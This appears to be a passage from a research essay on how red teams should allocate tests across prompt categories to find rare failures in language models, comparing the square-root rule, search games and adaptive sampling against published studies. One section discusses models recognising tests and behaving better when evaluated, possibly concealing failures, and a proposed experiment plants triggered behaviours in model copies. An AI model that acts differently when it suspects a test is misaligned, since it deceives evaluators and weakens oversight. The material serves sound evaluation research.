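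by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Neither side can improve on S. The square-root rule gives the same answer: if p is proportional to 1/s, then √(p/s) is proportional to 1/s as well. It does so only with the hit probabilities included, since the bare √p rule would give shares proportional to 1/√s.

In the five-cell example, the opponent would put the failure in E, the hardest cell to hit, 70 percent of the time and in D 23 percent of the time. S is again about 14,260 tests.

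Against an opponent, it hardly matters whether the tester wants a short search or the best chance of finding the failure within a budget. Nakai solved the game for a fixed amount of effort and found the same weights for both sides. The probability that n tests all miss the failure is e^(−n/S), which is 50 percent for 10,000 tests in the five-cell example. Without an opponent, the best shares depend heavily on the budget.

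If all N cells have the same hit probability s, remembering which cells have been tested saves less than half the search. The tester's best plan is to visit the cells in rotation from a random starting point, because an opponent who knew the starting point would choose the last cell. Lidbetter gives the mean number of tests as N/s − (N − 1)/2, compared with N/s for fixed sampling. The saving of (N − 1)/2 tests is nearly half the search if tests never miss, but a very small share of it if they rarely hit.

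The game with memory becomes much harder when hit probabilities differ. In Lidbetter's two-box example, searching the box that holds the target finds it with probability 1/2 if it is in the first box and 15/16 if it is in the second. If the opponent weights the boxes by 1/s, the searcher has a range of equally good replies, all of which take longer to find a target in the first box than in the second. The opponent would do better by using the first box more often, so the 1/s weights are not the solution. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) describes the general game as unsolved outside a few special cases, although each side has an optimal plan.

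Most attackers look for failures that training has left behind rather than hiding failures themselves, and they have good reason to start with the easy cells. A red team that treats them as hiders will put 70 percent of its tests in the cell where an attacker is least likely to succeed. If the failure follows the original five-cell prior, this allocation makes the search three and a half times as long as the √(p/s) rule does. The game suits planted failures, but for attackers who search, the team is better off with an ordinary prior that gives extra weight to the cells they are likely to try.

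### If the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. The hit probability, which is a fixed input to the square-root rule, then depends on how the team tests.

Models can often tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of both and measured how often each model rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, where guessing would give 50, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9 percent of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations.

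A simple model shows what this could do to the search. Suppose the AI model has only the cell to go on, believes that half of all prompts are tests, and knows both the testers' shares, q, and the users' shares, u. It takes a prompt from cell i for a test with probability q_i/(q_i + u_i), and when it does, it never fails. The hit probability drops from s_i to s_i·u_i/(q_i + u_i), so each test is worth less in a cell that the team tests far more than users visit it. The mean wait for a failure in cell i becomes

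1/(q_i·s_i) + 1/(u_i·s_i)

The second term does not depend on q, so the √(p/s) rule still gives the best shares. The term lengthens every search by the same amount, however the team divides its tests. For the coding assistant, if looks would otherwise never miss and users send equal numbers of requests of each type, the extra term is ten tests. The square-root rule then takes 16.8 tests and even sampling takes 20, so the saving shrinks from about a third to about a sixth.

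Real models seem to recognize tests more by a prompt's form than by its subject. When Williams and colleagues inspected the reasoning behind GPT-5.2's verdicts, they found mostly obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions. If so, recognition depends mainly on who or what writes the prompts, and shifting tests between cells does little to reduce it.

It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control a simulated robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, finding a failure would take about 1.6 times as long when the model always suspected a test as when it never did. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one episode the model's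 reasoning concluded that it was in a simulation and it carried out the hazardous task anyway.

Other results are just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and other work in which doing so had little effect on their answers. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counts of stated suspicion may be unreliable. Li and colleagues point out that recognising a simulation may also make a model behave worse, because nothing there has real consequences.

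Even a small chance of complete concealment can greatly affect the probability that a failure exists after a long search finds nothing. Suppose the team in the five-cell example is 90 percent sure that a failure exists and thinks that, if it does, there is a 10 percent chance that the model never shows it in a test. After 8,192 misses, the probability of a failure is 64 percent, compared with 50 percent if concealment were impossible. More tests of the same kind can't bring it below 47 percent.

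More realistic tests would get around this limit, but they are harder to direct at particular failures. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. By all three of their measures, signs that the model recognised a test were at most 2.6 times as common in these simulations as in real use. But the simulations include each kind of conversation in the same proportion as real use, so failures that are rare in use are also rare in the tests. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

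## What do tests of language models show?

No published study appears to have tried the square-root rule on the failures of an AI model. The closest evidence is one trial of the rule in a search for computer programs and several studies of how to allocate tests of language models. Most of these allocation studies count the failures found within a budget, whereas the rule minimises the wait for a single failure, so they test the rule's assumptions more than the rule itself.

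### The rule in a search for programs

Fijalkow, Lagarde and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search*, used square-root sampling to search for short programs that turn given inputs into given outputs. A neural network takes these input-output examples and assigns every possible program a probability, which serves as the prior. Running a program on the examples immediately shows whether it is right, so a correct program is never missed once it is sampled.

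The trial covered 137 tasks with a limit of 100 seconds each. The best method, which lists programs from the most to the least likely without repeats, solved 97. An older method called A* lists them in the same order but more slowly, and solved 85. Square-root sampling did slightly worse than A*. It wasted many draws on repeats but partly made up for this by generating 14,000 programs a second, compared with 6,000 for A*. A red team, whose tests are slow to run, would gain little from that speed.

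The result fits the theory, in which a searcher with memory does better than one who draws at random. But Fijalkow and colleagues did not include proportional or uniform sampling in the comparison, so the trial can't show whether square-root sampling is the best way to draw.

The square-root rule is harder to apply when a red team's prompts come from a language model. The rule applies to the probabilities of whole programs or prompts. Fijalkow and colleagues could adjust these probabilities exactly, because their programs come from a simple grammar. With a language model, the obvious shortcut of raising the temperature can give a very different distribution over whole prompts from the one the rule requires. Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities of each next token, and raising it makes them more even. At temperature 2, the model takes the square root of each token's probability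 and rescales the results at every step.

Suppose a prompt writer begins with A or B equally often, and A has one possible continuation while B has 100 equally likely ones. Under the square-root rule, one prompt in 11 should begin with A, and the search takes about 60 prompts on average. Sampling at temperature 2 still begins half of the prompts with A, so the search takes an average of 101, the same as under proportional or even sampling.

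### Learning from failures already found

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, come closest to comparing allocations at equal budgets. They recorded 824 runs of an airline booking agent on 70 scenarios, then replayed those runs using different methods of choosing the next scenario. Each failure scored from 1 point for a read-only request to 5 points for an irreversible action. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the highest possible score for each budget.

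| How the tester chooses scenarios | 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in turn | 25% | 37% | 81% |
| Mostly the highest failure rate so far | 66% | 70% | 99.9% |
| Mostly the highest failure rate times harm | 82% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 90% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86% | 90% | 99.7% |

In *Thompson sampling*, the tester draws a plausible failure rate for each scenario, based on the results so far, and runs the scenario with the highest draw. Here, the tester first multiplies each draw by the scenario's harm score. The last version also uses features known before any test, such as whether the scenario involves a payment, as a prior. These features helped noticeably only with budgets of up to 100 runs.

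This is weaker evidence for learning from results than it first appears, because the score counts every repeat of a failure. A tester can therefore score well by rerunning a scenario that has already failed. With 50 runs, taking each scenario in turn produced about 22 failures, all in different scenarios. The best adaptive method produced about 44, but these may have come from fewer scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury caution that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding a greater variety.

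The failures were also common, occurring in about four runs in ten, so a tester choosing at random would need only two or three runs on average to find the first. The square-root rule is almost no help in such a search.

The CART system of Zhang and colleagues also uses Thompson sampling, with budgets of 1,000 tests for chatbots and 3,200 for agents. In one set of experiments, seven models took turns writing the tests and judging the answers. The model under test was always Kimi K2.6, one of the seven. Replaying a fixed set of prompts gave failure rates between 0 and 5.5 percent, depending on the judge, while the adaptive runs gave between 8 and 77 percent. But CART rewrites its prompts as well as choosing where to test, and Zhang and colleagues did not run the same rewriting with an even allocation, so the higher failure rates can't be attributed to the allocation alone.

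We can also learn little about rare failures from these results because Thompson sampling, in both studies, starts with the same estimated failure rate for every scenario or category. Until a failure turns up, they differ only in how many tests each has passed. The method then tends to draw the highest failure rate for whichever has had the fewest tests, so it spreads the tests nearly evenly (apart from any weighting for harm).

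In one CART run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered each risk category once and found no failures. The thirteenth found one, and 58 of the 87 tests after the first 12 went to the two weakest categories. If a failure appeared only once in 10,000 tests, the method would have little to learn from for most of the search. The evidence supports learning from results once a team has found a failure, but it doesn't show how long a team would wait to find a first rare failure.

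### Do common failures point to rarer ones?

A team that hasn't yet found a rare failure could still learn where to look if common failures tend to occur in the same places. Broadwater and Broadwater tested this by training a program on the text of prompts and the results of their first five runs. They then took the prompts that had passed all five runs and used the program to rank them by how likely they seemed to fail. A separate set of 150 runs per prompt showed which ones actually failed. The program never trained on prompts from the same intent group as the ones it was ranking.

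For Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 of the 4,923 passing prompts failed at least once in the longer test. The top tenth of the ranking contained 201 of them, about 2.5 times as many as a random tenth would. For Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 40 of the 214 prompts that failed, or 1.9 times as many. Simply ranking prompts by how similar they were to prompts that had already failed did nearly as well, with ratios of 2.4 and 1.7. A second benchmark had only 2 to 21 such hidden failures in each condition, too few to draw firm conclusions.

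This is the best evidence that a red team can build a useful prior from earlier tests, but the prior is fairly weak by the standards of the square-root rule. A Qwen prompt in the top tenth is about three times as likely to hide a failure as one outside it, so a red team following the rule would test it 1.75 times as often. If all hidden failures were equally hard to hit, the average wait for one of them would be only about 4 percent shorter than under even sampling. The best search with memory would save about 7 percent. For Gemma, the rule would save less than 2 percent. A ranking with finer divisions would save somewhat more, but far less than the sixfold saving in the 1,010-cell example.

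Broadwater and Broadwater compared their ranking with a random choice of prompts, each tested 150 times. A stronger comparison would spread the same number of runs over all the prompts that passed, giving each one 15 runs instead of giving a tenth of them 150. Repeated runs of one prompt have diminishing returns, so on average the even spread finds at least as many failing prompts as the random tenth, and it may find more than the ranked tenth. As a rough guess, if the number of failing Qwen prompts grew with the logarithm of the number of runs, 15 more runs of each would reveal about 300 hidden failures, compared with 201.

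*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for spreading attempts across problems. A language model tries each problem in a set once, then tries each unsolved problem once more, and so on. For any budget, this solves at least as many problems on average as any other plan based on independent attempts, even though nobody knows in advance which problems are hard.

The same reasoning applies if a tester wants to find as many failing prompts as possible. Each pass makes a prompt look less likely to fail, so the tester should next try a prompt with the fewest passes. A prompt that has already failed needs no more tests, whereas Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's score rewards returning to known failures. The result favours testing many prompts and keeping track of the outcomes, but it assumes that the tester has no prior information about which prompts are more likely to fail. A tester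 with a ranking like Broadwater and Broadwater's should start with the top prompts and then broaden the search, much as the uniformly optimal plan does.

### Dividing tests among clusters

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compared two ways of dividing tests among groups of prompts, using 1,253 benchmark questions that at least one leading model had answered wrongly. Saban grouped the questions into 25 clusters, mainly by which of 18 models failed them. The aim was to rank the clusters from a model's weakest to its strongest. The table gives Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

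| Number of tests | Allocation by cluster size | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 250 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The large gap at the top is less impressive than it looks. Allocation by size is meant to give a cluster at least three tests before dividing the rest, whereas an even split of 25 tests gives each cluster only one. Ten tests can cover at most ten clusters, so a score of 0.94 can hardly describe a ranking of all 25. With 100 or more tests, the even split does slightly better because it measures the small clusters more precisely.

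The comparison therefore favours broad coverage once a team can run several tests per cluster. It doesn't test proportional sampling in the sense used for the square-root rule, because a cluster's size depends on how many questions of that kind the benchmarks happen to contain, not on its prior probability of failure. Ranking weaknesses is also a different goal from finding a hidden failure, and is closer to the estimation problem that Neyman allocation addresses.

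Saban's other results are more relevant to the prior. For the figures in the table, Saban built the clusters partly from the model under test. When Saban used only the other 17 models, the score of allocation by size fell from 0.94 to 0.33 with 10 tests, and from 0.96 to 0.82 with 500. So a new model's weaknesses only partly follow the pattern of earlier models.

Even so, results from earlier models are useful. Saban used the most similar other model to predict in which clusters a model would fail more than half the questions. Given one cluster that met this threshold and one that didn't, the method ranked the two correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a majority vote of the other models. But nobody has shown that the method works for failures that occur once in 10,000 tests.

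### The prompt writer may matter more than the allocation

The square-root rule treats the hit probability as given, but in these studies it varies widely with the source of the prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Kimi, the average failure rate was 13 percent when Gemini wrote the tests and 58 percent when GPT-5.5 did, under the same rule for choosing risk categories. The choice of test-writing model accounted for 74 percent of the variation between runs, and the choice of judge for 6 percent. Each pairing had only one run, so chance explains some of the variation.

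Eshra and colleagues found larger differences for rarer behaviour. They measured how often random 40-token prompts made a model produce an extremely long or repetitive answer. A fixed procedure generated the prompts using a second model's vocabulary. Switching to a different second model changed the measured probability by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, Qwen3.8-27B gave extremely repetitive answers to 5 percent of the prompts based on one model's vocabulary and to fewer than 0.1 percent of those based on another's.

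A team would need a very uneven and accurate prior to match a fiftyfold rise in hit probability by changing only the allocation of tests. It may therefore do better to try several prompt writers before refining the allocation, though a writer that often triggers common failures won't necessarily trigger rare ones.

It is hard to tell from a small trial which model a red team should use to write its prompts. Jones and colleagues considered a team with a fixed budget that can use a cheap model to write many prompts or a better model, 10 to 100 times as expensive, to write fewer. The team's aim was to find the single prompt most likely to produce a particular output. Choosing by forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model was right 63 percent of the time. Always choosing the model that was more often the right choice would have been right 54 percent of the time. A team may therefore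 know only roughly which model has the better ratio of cost to hit probability.

Eshra and colleagues also show that a tester can learn from tests that don't produce a failure. At its high reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote at least 20,000 tokens for an estimated one in 3,000 of the prompts. With 3,700 independent tests, a tester would expect about one such answer and would have a 29 percent chance of seeing none. The staged method used the same number of tests but moved towards prompts with longer answers, raising its threshold from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then 20,000.

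This favours learning from results over fixed sampling, provided testers can see near misses. The square-root rule assumes they can't, because the tester learns from a miss only that this test did not find the failure. Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary random sampling only for more common events, and did not compare ways of dividing tests among cells.

### An experiment that would decide

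To test the rule directly, researchers would need to know where the failures are. They could plant failures by training copies of a model to show a harmless behaviour, such as ending an answer with a set phrase, whenever a prompt in a chosen cell meets a certain condition. If about 1 in 50 test prompts from that cell meet the condition, the hit probability is about 1 in 50. One copy could have several planted failures, each with its own phrase.

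A set phrase also makes grading reliable. In Saban's tests of agents, a language model used as a judge marked one family of attacks as successful in 73 to 100 percent of runs, although the agents never carried out the network command that the attack called for.

Suppose the researchers use 110 cells and give the testers a prior with 9 percent in each of ten likely cells and 0.1 percent in each of the other hundred. All methods use the same prompt writer and grader, and every test costs the same. The theory predicts these mean search times:

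| Method | Prior is right | Likely cells really hold only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 5,500 | 45,100 |
| Even sampling | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Square-root rule | 1,900 | 8,900 |
| Best search with memory, hit probability known | 1,260 | 7,000 |

The researchers should add two more adaptive methods. One is Thompson sampling without a prior, which should do little better than even sampling because the search ends at the first failure. The other is the search with memory, using only a rough estimate of the hit probability, as a real red team would.

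For each method, the researchers can run 100 searches for failures planted in likely cells and 100 for failures planted in unlikely ones, instead of planting failures in proportion to the prior. They can then weight the two averages by the prior, which gives every mean in the first column with a standard error of less than 10 percent. The same searches, weighted differently, also give the second column.

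Running the four methods in the table live would take about 8 million tests, 5 million of them for proportional sampling. Researchers could reduce this number by recording each model's answers once and replaying them for every method, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury did.

If the results differ from the table, the most likely reason is that real cells don't behave like boxes. For example, a planted behaviour might spread to neighbouring cells, or similar prompts might succeed and fail together. Varying the size of the failure region and the hit probability between cells would show how much these effects change the results.

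Planted failures can't show whether red teams have good priors, but researchers could test this on a model that has been in use for some time. They would ask a team to set its prior using only what was known at release, then count how many of the failures discovered later lie in the cells the team favoured. In the 110-cell design, with equal hit probabilities, the square-root rule beats sampling all cells evenly only if the ten favoured cells contain more than 49 percent of those failures, and it beats proportional sampling unless they contain about 99 percent or more.
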